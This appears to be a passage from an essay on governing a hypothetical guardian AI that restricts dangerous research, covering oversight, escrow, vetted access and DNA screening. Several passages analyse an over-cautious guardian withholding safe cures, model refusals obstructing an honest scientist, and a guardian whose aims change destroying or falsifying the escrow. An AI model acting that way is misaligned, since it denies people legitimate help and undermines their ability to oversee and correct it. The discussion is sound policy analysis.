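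The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that whole societies can lose skills in a similar way when too few people practise them. His 2004 paper *Demography and Cultural Evolution* uses the example of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites, but not in those from about the last 3,500 years.

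In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most learners end up less skilled than that expert, but a few do better through luck or inventiveness. If α measures how far a typical learner falls short, β how much learners vary, and N how many there are, then average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the expert. Skill declines when N is below

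e^(α/β − 0.577)

A fairly easy skill with α = 7β needs about 620 learners to maintain it. A harder skill with α = 9β needs about 4,550, so a population of 4,000 would slowly lose it.

Krist Vaesen and three co-authors criticised such models in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They argue that population size has this effect only under implausible conditions. For example, learners must be able to find and copy the best expert in the population, whereas children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. The paper also argues that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. A tool may also be missing because people gave it up when they no longer needed it, rather than because they lost the skill to make it.

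Laboratory evidence gives Henrich some support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to build things in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the complicated design. But playing a computer game is very different from living on an island for 10,000 years, and the Tasmanian case remains doubtful.

The dispute matters less for a guardian because N is the number of people who practise a skill, not the number who use its results. Eight billion people might take the antiviral, but in a restricted field nobody would be learning to design one.

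### If the guardian fails

A guardian might fail because of an accident, an attack or a mistake in its own design, or its aims might change. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1 per cent a year. The chance that it fails at least once in a thousand years is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

To bring this down to 1 per cent, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 100,000. People could not confirm such a figure by experience, because by the rule of three, a century without a failure would show only that the yearly chance was probably below 3 per cent.

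Over such a long period, it matters a great deal whether people could recover. If they could recover from nine failures out of ten, and then had a guardian as reliable as before, the chance of a failure they could not recover from would be

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

This is the same improvement as making the guardian ten times more reliable, and it may be easier to achieve.

Recovering a lost technology takes records, trained people, tools and time. The NNSA was short of some of these when it set out to remake Fogbank, and people trying to reopen a restricted field would be much worse off.

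| What recovery needs | Fogbank in 2000 | A restricted field after the guardian's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A few from the 1980s | Old textbooks from before the ban, if anyone had kept them |
| Trained people | Hardly anyone who had made it, but many weapons scientists | Nobody in the field, and some scientists in neighbouring ones |
| Tools | A pilot plant and modern laboratories | General laboratory equipment, and any fabricators that still worked |
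| Time | About eight years, with the old warheads still in service | As long as stocks and older technology lasted |

A population trained only to use products would lack most of this. Doctors would know the dose of the antiviral and engineers would know the safe load on a beam, which would help them make the remaining supplies last but not produce more. A knowledge escrow that opened when the guardian failed could provide the records, but people would need years to learn to read them and longer to acquire the tacit knowledge that no record contains.

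Stockpiles give people time to work out how to make a drug themselves. Scientists took about 65 years to get from the first evidence of viruses, in the 1890s, to the first approved antiviral drug in 1963. Scientists repeating that work would probably be much faster, because they would know that a cure was possible and might have the old textbooks. If they needed 20 years and the stocks lasted ten, people would still be without the drug for ten years.

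Older technology can fill such a gap if somebody has maintained it. Thallium scans kept many heart clinics working in 2010, and one American company raised its thallium output by almost 300 per cent. But AuntMinnie reports a study in which thallium's share of one type of scan fell from 68 per cent in 2010 to 5 per cent in 2021, and American production has been very limited since September 2022. People let a substitute decline because the better product works, so the substitute may be gone when they need it.

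Recovery would also be dangerous. The scientists would be rushing through research that the guardian had judged too risky for people, without the guardian to stop anyone who misused it.

### Today's suppliers fail too

A competent guardian might well be more reliable than the suppliers people have now. The isotope shortage came from old reactors, badly coordinated repairs and prices too low to pay for spare capacity. A guardian could build new plants on several continents, keep some in reserve and replace each before it wore out. The present world also has near-monopolies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced computer chips.

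Which arrangement is better depends largely on how long recovery takes. Suppose that today's suppliers of some essential product have one bad shortage every ten years, and that each cuts the supply by a fifth for a year. On average, people lose

0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent

of what they need. A guardian that failed completely about once in 1,000 years would do equally badly if people took 20 years to restore the supply, since 20 is 2 per cent of 1,000. If they could do it in five years, the guardian would be clearly better on average, and if they needed 100, clearly worse.

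A rare total loss does more harm than frequent small losses, even when the average loss is the same. Canadian hospitals coped with about a fifth fewer scans by treating the most urgent patients first, but rationing can't help when supply stops completely. The guardian's failure would also stop many products at once. When the Canadian reactor broke down, its engineers could still buy steel, welding equipment and computers from companies outside the isotope business. The argument for the guardian's reliability is therefore strong for ordinary breakdowns, such as a fire at one factory, but much weaker for a failure of the guardian itself.

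### Losing the ability to do without it

People could become this dependent without anyone deciding that they should. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar process in which people could lose control of their future to AI without a sudden takeover. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human workers, that need weakens, and so does people's power to correct institutions that stop serving them. Changes in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, and according to the paper, the loss of control could become permanent.

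Kulveit and his co-authors do not assume an aligned guardian. Much of their argument would not apply while the guardian stayed aligned, because an AI that really wanted what was good for people would treat them well without pressure from them. But if its aims changed after 300 years, people could not refuse its terms, because they would have no laboratories or factories of their own.

This could happen even in fields the guardian left open. NorthStar could not compete with subsidised reactors, so a drug company could hardly compete with a superintelligence that gave its medicines away. Older factories would close, and fewer students would train to work in them. Each closure would make sense by itself, because the guardian's medicines would be better.

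An aligned guardian could try to prevent this by paying people to keep older industries going. This can be expensive. When Fogbank delayed the warheads, the American assembly plant spent $24 million in one year on staying ready, including on maintaining its technicians' skills. The guardian could also hold drills in which a region went without one of the guardian's products for a month. Some patients would get worse treatment during a drill, so the guardian would have to choose the products carefully. But if a region's hospitals could not manage without a product, people would find out while the guardian could still restore the supply.

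## Who decides what is released, and who can object?

The guardian would choose which product to withdraw for such a drill, and would make many other decisions on everyone's behalf. People would find most of those harder to dispute, because the reasons would fall within the restricted field.

| Decision | What people might ask | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which fields to restrict | Does the ban cover more than it has to? | Where in the field the dangerous results lie |
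| Which problems to work on | Why this disease before that one? | How hard each cure would be to find |
| Which products to release | Was this refusal necessary? | How someone could misuse or decode the product |
| Who receives them | Why did another country get it first? | What the guardian expects people in each country to do |
| In what order | Why do we have to wait? | Which products are dangerous together |
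| What to say about refusals | Is this the real reason? | The reason that the guardian is keeping back |

Someone who objected might be told only that the reason was too dangerous to explain. This could be true, since an explanation might reveal how to make a weapon. But a guardian that had made a mistake, or was being far too cautious, would give the same answer.

Some of these decisions depend less on secret information than they seem to. Whether to work first on a disease that kills a few children or one that disables many old people is largely a question of what people value. They could debate it in public and give the guardian their ranking, though they would have to rely on its estimates of how long each cure would take. They could also require it to supply every country on the same day. People could control a good deal by agreeing on general rules like these in advance, even if they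 could not judge individual refusals.

### Over-classification

American officials have long had the power to decide what is too dangerous to publish. In the 1990s, Congress set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to examine how they used it. The commission's *Rethinking Classification* (1997) concluded that officials were keeping more secrets than national security required.

Estimates of how many documents were classified unnecessarily varied widely. The office that oversees classification put the figure at between 1 and 10 per cent. The staff of two House subcommittees had proposed rules in 1985 under which roughly nine-tenths of classified documents would no longer qualify, and a former executive secretary of the National Security Council thought only 10 per cent of classification protected legitimate secrets. All of them knew the system well, and they probably disagreed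 more about how much risk justified a secret than about what the documents contained. A guardian's critics would have the same disagreement even if they could read its files.

Much of the excess classification was habit. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a family day for its employees because the person who signed it was under cover, although leaving out the name would have solved the problem. When the Commission's staff asked why certain slides were classified, officials said this was just how they prepared their materials. About three million people in government and industry could mark information as classified, most of them with little or no training.

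A guardian would not be careless in this way, and if it was aligned, it would not try to hide its own embarrassments. It might still be too cautious. Everyone would see the mistake if it released a product that led to a catastrophe, but there might never be evidence that a medicine it withheld would have been safe, so it could go on withholding safe medicines for centuries.

### The hydrogen bomb article

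Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless officials have released it. The government has applied this rule even to ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves, and a guardian would do the same in a restricted field.

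Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months piecing together the design of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

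In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) stopped publication of the article in March. Warren did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry, but it might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He based the ruling on what he called the "disparity of risk". People could later correct the error if he wrongly stopped the magazine, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to thermonuclear war, which nobody could correct.

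This argument depends too little on how likely the disaster is. A guardian could describe a terrible outcome for almost anything in a restricted field, so by this reasoning it would always win.

The defendants also had great difficulty contesting the government's evidence. Morland and the editors turned down security clearances because they would have had to promise silence. Their lawyers accepted clearances, but then could not tell their clients what they had learned. The Federation of American Scientists suggested a panel of independent experts, but Warren thought it would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had from eminent scientists. He offered mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with clearances, but the two sides did not agree to it.

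The defence then showed that two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three ideas it was trying to protect. In a second ruling that June, Warren kept the ban in place, reasoning that officials had not made the reports public by releasing them by mistake. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, he also wrote a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read.

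The government dropped the case in September because other people had found the secret too. A Wisconsin newspaper had printed a letter about it by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether Warren had been right. Nobody has shown that the article helped a country to build a bomb, though such help would be hard to detect.

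Under a guardian, nobody could do what Hansen did, because the ban would cover hobbyists. An objector would have only the formal procedure, which failed in this case.

### Reviewers, committees and deadlines

Since 1995, people have been able to appeal to a panel of senior officials with clearances when an agency refuses their request for a secret document. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) reports that, of 3,168 documents since 1996, the panel released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and upheld the agency on 803. It therefore overruled the agencies at least partly on about three-quarters of the documents, even though most of its members come from departments that keep secrets themselves. The proportion for all secret documents would presumably be lower, because people appeal only when they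 think they have a case.

The panel is extremely slow. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), it decided 14 appeals that year and closed 44 others without a decision, while 34 new ones arrived. About 1,200 were waiting. At that rate the panel would need

1,200 / (14 + 44 − 34) = 50 years

to clear them.

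The Moynihan Commission found that Congress hardly ever checked how agencies applied the classification rules, and that only a few members were told anything about the most sensitive programmes, and only orally. The Commission wanted a law to govern the whole system, and its members in Congress introduced a bill, which the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* describes. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, later told Congress that most of the Commission's recommendations had never been carried out (National Security Archive, 2016).

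Deadlines have released far more records. American agencies must review most historically valuable records by the time they are 25 years old, and the records become public unless an approved exemption applies, so whoever wants to keep a secret has to justify it. According to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017), agencies reviewed about 102 million pages under this and related programmes in the 2016 fiscal year and declassified about 44 million. The Commission had proposed stricter limits, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls overhaul secrecy system* describes as ten years unless an agency renewed the secret, and 30 years unless it could show that disclosure would do harm.

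Even a deadline does not always lead to the release of the documents people most want. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board, in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), was still asking for the release of 17 interviews from the 9/11 Commission, including those with the president and vice president. The Commission had wanted them made public.

These remedies work better when the reviewer can understand the decision. The appeals panel can overrule an agency because its members, with advice from specialists, can follow the agency's reasons. A human reviewer might be unable to follow a superintelligent guardian's reasons for thinking a molecule dangerous, however long it spent explaining them. The reviewer would also have to learn some of the restricted science, and could then leak it. A legislative committee would have the same problems, with more people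 who could leak the science. A second AI of similar ability could judge the science, but people would then have to trust that AI.

Human reviewers could still catch some abuses without understanding the science. American rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A reviewer could check whether the guardian's refusals always favoured one country, or whether it had refused one hospital something it gave to another.

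Enforcing a deadline takes no expertise, so it is the remedy least affected by a gap in intelligence between the guardian and people. But a deadline is safe only if secrets become less dangerous with age. A warship's sailing date is harmless a month later, but an easy way to start a pandemic stays dangerous until people have a defence against it. The United States does not apply its 25-year declassification rule to nuclear secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act. A guardian could accept a firm deadline for releasing records of how it made its decisions, and a much more flexible one for the science.

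The guardian could also let reviewers see old refusals once the danger had passed. If they picked 100 of these at random and found every one justified, they could conclude by the rule of three that probably fewer than 3 per cent of such refusals were mistaken. This would be the best available check on over-caution, but it would cover only the refusals that the guardian had judged safe to open.

### The benevolent doorkeeper

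If the guardian passed every such check and always decided wisely, the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still say that people were not free. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit starts from Isaiah Berlin's metaphor, in which a person is free when all the doors in front of them are open, including doors they do not want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if the doorkeeper never does so, a person who walks through relies on the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls this domination, and holds that it takes away freedom even when the person with the power is kind.

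On this view, nobody dominates a patient whose disease can't be treated, but a patient whose cure the guardian withholds depends on the guardian's will, even if they are no sicker. That dependence would remain even if people stopped minding it. Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant only getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Likewise, people who lost all interest in virology would be no freer to study it.

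According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that domination comes in degrees and that a dominating power is in some sense unconstrained. Rules and appeals might therefore reduce a guardian's domination. Republican philosophers like Pettit can accept a powerful state if its citizens control it. But people could not force a guardian to obey the rules, so it would follow them only because it chose to, and people would again depend on its goodwill.

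A common reply is that people already accept the authority of experts they cannot check, and are better off for it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that an authority is normally justified if people would act on their own reasons more successfully by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. Most people would handle dangerous viruses better by following a guardian's instructions. Raz added that this holds only where acting correctly matters more than making the decision oneself. That condition is easier to accept for laboratory safety than for the direction of a whole science.

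Trust in doctors also rests on safeguards that a guardian would remove. A patient can get a second opinion or sue, and the surgeon does not forbid the patient's children to study medicine. People could check the guardian's advice in fields that remain open, but its record there would be better evidence of its ability than of how it behaved where nobody could check. The reply justifies following a guardian's warnings, but it does not show that people lose nothing by being unable to refuse.

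In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected to strong governance on more practical grounds. Bostrom had said almost nothing about its disadvantages because he thought people already knew them. Hanson answered that anyone who looks for new reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for new dangers in it. He also doubted that individuals were becoming able to do more damage, since he had seen no data showing this. Nielsen's more recent judgement that bioengineering plausibly gives small groups this power counts against that doubt.

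Hanson's other worry, that people who plan around unlikely disasters will plan badly for everything else, applies more directly. It resembles the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law, which Warren quoted in 1979 just before offering the two sides mediation. The history of classification gives Hanson some support, because the system that protects the design of the hydrogen bomb also kept a memo about a family day secret. He would improve people's ability to govern before giving anyone more power. That is sensible advice if there is time, but a guardian's supporters would say that a dangerous technology may arrive first.

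### A cure that points to a weapon

Imagine a disease that kills 10,000 people a year. The guardian finds a tablet that cures it, but any good chemist who analysed the tablet would discover a process in the body that a weapon could attack. The guardian estimates that such a weapon would kill 100 million people. Releasing the tablet would then save lives on average only if it raised the yearly chance of an attack by less than

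10,000 / 100,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

Suppose the guardian estimates the increase in risk at 1 in 3,000. The expected loss is then about 33,000 lives a year, so it refuses to release the product. If its estimate is ten times too high, the true expected loss is only about 3,300 lives a year, and 10,000 patients are dying each year because of an error they cannot find.

Warren's disparity of risk does not settle this case, because people can die whether the guardian wrongly withholds something or wrongly releases it. Warren could say that a mistake in favour of secrecy was reversible because only the freedom of the press was at stake.

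Before refusing, the guardian should look for a safer way to treat the patients, such as another molecule that reveals less. It could also give the drug in its own clinics and keep each patient there until no trace was left in their blood. This would be easy to accept for a week-long treatment, but patients who needed the drug daily for life would have to live in the clinic, and some would probably choose to.

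If none of this was possible, the guardian would have to decide what to tell the patients. Announcing that it had a cure for their disease that was too dangerous to release would show weapon-makers which disease to study. Saying nothing would protect the secret, but patients could not appeal a refusal they didn't know about. The guardian might instead publish the total number of people who had died that year of diseases it could have cured, without naming the diseases. The public could then debate whether the guardian was accepting too little risk, but patients still would not know whether their own disease was included.

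The patients would have a stronger claim on the guardian than on an ordinary company that decided not to sell a drug, because the guardian stopped everyone else from looking for a cure when it closed the field. Similarly, a lifeguard who orders other swimmers out of the water has more responsibility than a passer-by for someone who is drowning. The guardian would therefore owe the patients a serious and continuing search for another treatment, and the best care available in the meantime. It would also owe them an advocate who knows about the refusal and can argue against it, even though one more person would know the secret.

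If the guardian's estimate is right, the patients are probably not owed the tablet itself, because other people would bear a risk they have not agreed to. But the guardian could work on removing that risk by developing a defence against the weapon and giving it to everyone. It could then release the tablet to the patients who were still alive.

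## Could more understanding be shared without sharing the danger?

A guardian that held back a cure until it had a defence against the matching weapon would be compromising between full secrecy and full openness. Other compromises would let people understand more of a restricted field, and some already exist on a small scale for DNA synthesis and AI models.

### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

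*Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), an updated edition of a 1986 book, proposes two machines for a world in which assemblers can build things atom by atom. One is a limited assembler, which makes only what its builders programmed it to make, such as houses or computers. It cannot copy itself, or can do so only a fixed number of times. People would get goods from it much as they would from a guardian that releases only its products.

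The other machine is a sealed assembler laboratory, about the size of a thumb, which plugs into a home computer. Its work space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Sensors, a small incendiary charge and a shell of diamond composite surround it. If anyone tries to break in, the charge destroys everything inside. People could therefore build whatever they liked there, even dangerous self-copying machines, and only information could leave. After a public safety review of a design, limited assemblers could make the object for everyone.

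*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, suggests that researchers could also use such laboratories remotely. Someone in Texas could run an experiment at a guarded site in Maine.

The sealed laboratory does the opposite of product-only release by sharing the knowledge and keeping the objects inside. This works when the danger lies in an object that people cannot make anywhere else. The design of a destructive self-copying machine does little harm if every assembler outside the laboratories is too limited to build it. The planners of 1946 reasoned similarly when they proposed to share atomic knowledge and control the uranium.

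The laboratory's seal doesn't protect against a dangerous idea, because someone who used the laboratory to discover Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal could then buy the glass and metal outside. The seal offers partial protection against a virus design, which is harmless only while nobody can get the DNA made without a check.

Drexler did not expect the arrangement to last. He thought only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could prevent independent development indefinitely. He also thought such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the technology itself. The sealed laboratories would delay that development, and engineers could use them to test defences against the worst machines they could invent. If a guardian AI released only the products of its research, people could not help with that work.

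### Explanations that stop short of a recipe

The guardian could also explain a product without saying how to design or make one. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, doubts that this works for technology. People can disclose some facts and withhold others, such as the number of warheads a country has. But practical knowledge has many uses, and there is "no sweet spot" where someone knows enough for the good uses but not the bad ones. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

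A guardian's explanations would need to accomplish less, because the product would already provide the benefit. If the product were an antiviral, the guardian could publish what the drug does in the human body, including which enzyme breaks it down, and say very little about the virus. Doctors would then understand the drug's side effects much better than how it treats the infection.

Small explanations add up, though. Suppose a weapon-maker has a million possible designs to test, and each explanation rules out nine-tenths of those that remain. The first still leaves 100,000, which may look safe enough. After six, the number left is

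1,000,000 × 0.1⁶ = 1

The guardian would have to judge each explanation together with everything it had already published.

### Vetted researchers

The guardian could share its research in detail with a few trusted scientists, rather than sharing a little with everyone. AI companies took a similar approach to model access in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because useful and harmful work can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An update in August cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

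Professionals could apply for more access. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people in security and the life sciences, at first only in American organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* extended access to eligible academic laboratories.

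These programmes are too new for anyone to judge their effect on science, but the restricted tools seem valuable. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. This was the company's own test, so it shows only what vetted scientists could gain.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but two Chinese models that anyone can download answered, and Quick gave each 85 per cent. One question with one marker proves little, but in this case the refusal obstructed an honest scientist and would hardly have hindered a dishonest one, who could have used the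 downloadable models. A guardian's ban would remove those models, so its refusals would stop both scientists.

The limits on what models will answer also change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) divides 542 biology questions into those that models should not answer, those for verified researchers and those for everyone. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. Researchers relying on such a model could not be sure from month to month what it would help them with.

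Credentials are weak evidence of good intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and complains that the company acted voluntarily and that there was no law to fall back on if it had not.

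Suppose 100,000 scientists apply to a guardian for access, and ten of them mean harm. If its vetting rejects 90 per cent of those ten and 5 per cent of the others, it would turn away about 5,000 honest people and still admit one dangerous one. If the guardian only lets scientists use a tool, it can watch for misuse and cut that person off, as Anthropic did. But it cannot take back a theory it has taught them, so one dangerous person is enough to cause harm.

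### Structured access

Shevlane proposes "structured access," which separates the tool from the information inside it. An AI model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it through an interface. The developer can set different rules for different users, limit the number of requests, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

A guardian could let biologists run experiments on its simulator of viral infection. A biologist could change one feature of a cell, see the predicted effect and gradually build up a theory, much as Go players learned from programs that never explained their moves. The guardian would have to block some experiments and ration the simulator's answers so that nobody could use them to train a copy.

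Structured access also lets critics examine a hidden model. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. A guardian could do the same and provide a zero-knowledge proof that it had run the program honestly.

One objection is that the owner of the interface gains a lot of power. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a technology does not give them any say in how other people use it, and the already powerful may gain the most. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy, but the police still make the arrests. Governments could also set the rules for access. Such rules are a good answer when the owner is a company, which a government can regulate, but a weak one when it is a guardian that nobody can compel.

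### Screening against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, but a public list of what to look for would also give people ideas for weapons. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders without revealing the list to the companies or the orders to the service itself.

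The company's computer cuts the order into overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long, and converts each into a number M. It disguises M with a random number β before sending it to the servers that hold the secret key k. They apply the key and return the result, and the company's computer removes the disguise. In a simple version of the calculation, where disguising and applying the key both mean raising to a power, this gives

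((M^β)^k)^(1/β) = M^k

The servers never have access to M, and the company never learns the key k. A separate database holds the hazards in the same scrambled form and reports any match. The key is split into shares across several servers, for example five, and any three can do the calculation. The servers regularly change their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them between changes to get the key.

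By design, nobody knows the whole list of hazards, and a scientist who discovers a new threat can add it without telling the people who run the servers. In a test on 67 million letters of DNA that customers had ordered, more than 99 per cent of the sequences passed. Every gene the system would have refused was closely related to a listed hazard. Laboratories with permission to work on dangerous organisms can get exemptions.

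There are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible 30-letter pieces of DNA, so testing them all at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years. An attacker would do better to try pieces of known viruses, so SecureDNA also limits how many requests each company can make. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around those limits. The servers did not properly check who was making a request, so an attacker who got an honest company to connect to a corrupted server could pose as that company. Version 1.1.0 fixed this flaw.

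Sherman and colleagues found the flaw by studying the public source code and modelling the system mathematically, without seeing the list. Outsiders could examine a guardian's screening software in the same way, but they would find it harder to tell whether the list itself was too long or included something harmless that somebody wanted to suppress.

SecureDNA cannot stop a person who buys a synthesis machine, which costs less than $50,000, or who orders from a laboratory that doesn't screen. A guardian could require screening in every machine. It could also add any dangerous design that appeared in a sealed laboratory to the screening list, although it would then have to watch everybody's experiments.

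### Publishing later

Some knowledge becomes much less dangerous once people have a defence. Suppose that each person who catches an engineered virus infects five others. If people mix evenly, an outbreak shrinks when more than

1 − 1/5 = 80 per cent

of them are immune. A guardian could promise to publish its research on the virus once a vaccine had protected, say, 90 per cent of people in every country. Critics could check a condition like this, and it would stop an over-cautious guardian from putting off publication for ever.

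But the research might also show how to alter the virus so that the vaccine no longer worked. The guardian would need a defence against every weapon the theory made possible, which is a far harder condition to meet. If only the guardian could make the vaccine and the guardian failed, people would still have the published theory but would soon have no protection.

Publishing dangerous research may still do harm after a complete defence is in place. If every computer changed to new encryption, publishing the attack on the old kind would still expose any earlier messages that eavesdroppers had recorded. It might never be safe to publish how to make a bomb from glass and metal.

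### Knowledge escrow

A guardian could also write down everything it learned and lock the record away in case the guardian failed. This knowledge escrow would need several keyholders, since any one of them might be bribed or deceived. They should have different interests and live far apart, so rival governments would be better than nine officials in one capital. Shamir's method of dividing a secret suits this well, because a group with too few shares could not recover the secret even with the best computers.

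Requiring more keyholders to agree makes the escrow less likely to open by mistake, but more likely to stay shut in an emergency. Suppose there are nine keyholders, each with a 5 per cent chance of being tricked into agreeing when the guardian is working, and a 20 per cent chance of being out of reach when it has failed.

| Keyholders needed | Chance that it opens by mistake | Chance that it stays shut when people need it |
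|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0.8 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 5 of 9 | About 1 in 30,000 | 2 per cent |
| 7 of 9 | About 1 in 39 million | 26 per cent |

These figures hold only if the keyholders make mistakes independently. Someone who faked a breakdown, perhaps by cutting the guardian's communications, might fool most of them at once. A 90-day waiting period would help, because a working guardian could easily show in that time that it had not failed.

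A guardian whose aims had changed would object too, so its objection should not be final. The rules could require five keyholders if the guardian stayed silent and seven if it objected. A guardian with changed aims might also have destroyed the escrow or filled it with false information. Keyholders could reduce this risk by storing copies the guardian could not alter, and by occasionally opening a harmless section and following its instructions, which would also give some people practice.

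The escrow could open in stages, starting with the manufacturing instructions for the antiviral. These would let people keep patients supplied while revealing much less than the theory behind the drug, and people might never need to open the rest.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Leakage | Understanding people keep | Dependence on the guardian | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
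| Product-only release | Mainly through reverse engineering | Very little | High | How the product behaves |
| Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers | No objects, but any idea | A great deal | Medium: people design, but its machines build | Designs, before anyone makes them |
| Partial explanation | Low at first, but it adds up | Some | High | Whether the explanation fits the product |
| Vetted researchers | High if they learn the theory | A great deal, for a few people | Medium | A lot, but the checkers must keep quiet |
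| Structured access | Medium, through copying the answers | Whatever people can learn from results | High, since it can end access | Results, and some of the workings at arm's length |
| Hidden-list screening | Low: only whether something matches | Most of the field, if the science stays open | Medium | The software, but not the list |
| Delayed publication | None at first, then everything | None at first, then everything | High until publication | Everything, but late |
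| Knowledge escrow | None unless it opens or someone steals it | None while it stays shut | Lower, if people can use the contents | Only the sections that keyholders open |

The antiviral is the hardest of the three products to explain safely, because so much of the danger is in ideas. The guardian could publish the drug's effects on the body, let biologists ask its simulator a limited number of questions, and put the manufacturing instructions in escrow. If the drug worked against every virus that anyone could design, it might itself make the theory safe to publish.

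Most of the danger with the strong material comes from the machines that make it. The guardian could probably publish an explanation of why the material is strong, and let engineers work on new versions in sealed laboratories. Someone who wanted a transparent version could then try to design it instead of asking the guardian for one.

The fabricator fits Drexler's scheme best. As a limited assembler, it would make only objects from an approved catalogue, but its owners could add to the catalogue by inventing things in sealed laboratories. It could also check each order against a hidden list, which a thief would not find by taking the machine apart. But if a billion owners each submitted one design a year for approval, about 32 would arrive every second, far too many for the public review Drexler had in mind. The guardian would have to do most of the reviewing, and people would again be relying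 on its judgement of what was safe.
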